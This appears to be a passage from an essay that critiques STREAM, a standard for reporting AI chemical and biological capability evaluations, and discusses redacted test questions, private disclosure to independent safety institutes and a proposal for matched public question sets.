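STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. The developer of Retort, the invented model, could get full marks for a careful account of a poor chemistry quiz. The developer could also get full marks without testing chemistry at all, because STREAM applies to each test that a report includes and none of its criteria requires a chemical one. Its example of a threat description is about a novice making a biological weapon, and its sample question is about modifying a pathogen.

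The standard balances openness against the risk of publishing dangerous information. Developers have to show at least one question with an answer, but they may black out the sensitive parts. They can also give details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. They lose no points for doing so. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share details privately with such institutes, and argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

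The sample answer in STREAM has two blocks redacted, of roughly 600 and 450 words. The remaining text shows the length and structure of a good answer, and a note gives the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. But a chemist couldn't tell whether the question needed specialised knowledge of a threat or only a good degree, because that depends on the redacted text. For dual-use chemistry, the details that developers have most reason to hide are often the ones outsiders need to check what the test measures.

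If asked, an independent body could report what share of the secret questions a good chemist with no defence experience could answer. STREAM doesn't require this, and its checklist doesn't mention matched ordinary questions. Developers could publish a matched set of ordinary questions in full, along with the scores on both sets, and let the independent body confirm that the secret questions are equally hard. Any chemist could then check the ordinary questions while the secret ones stayed unpublished.
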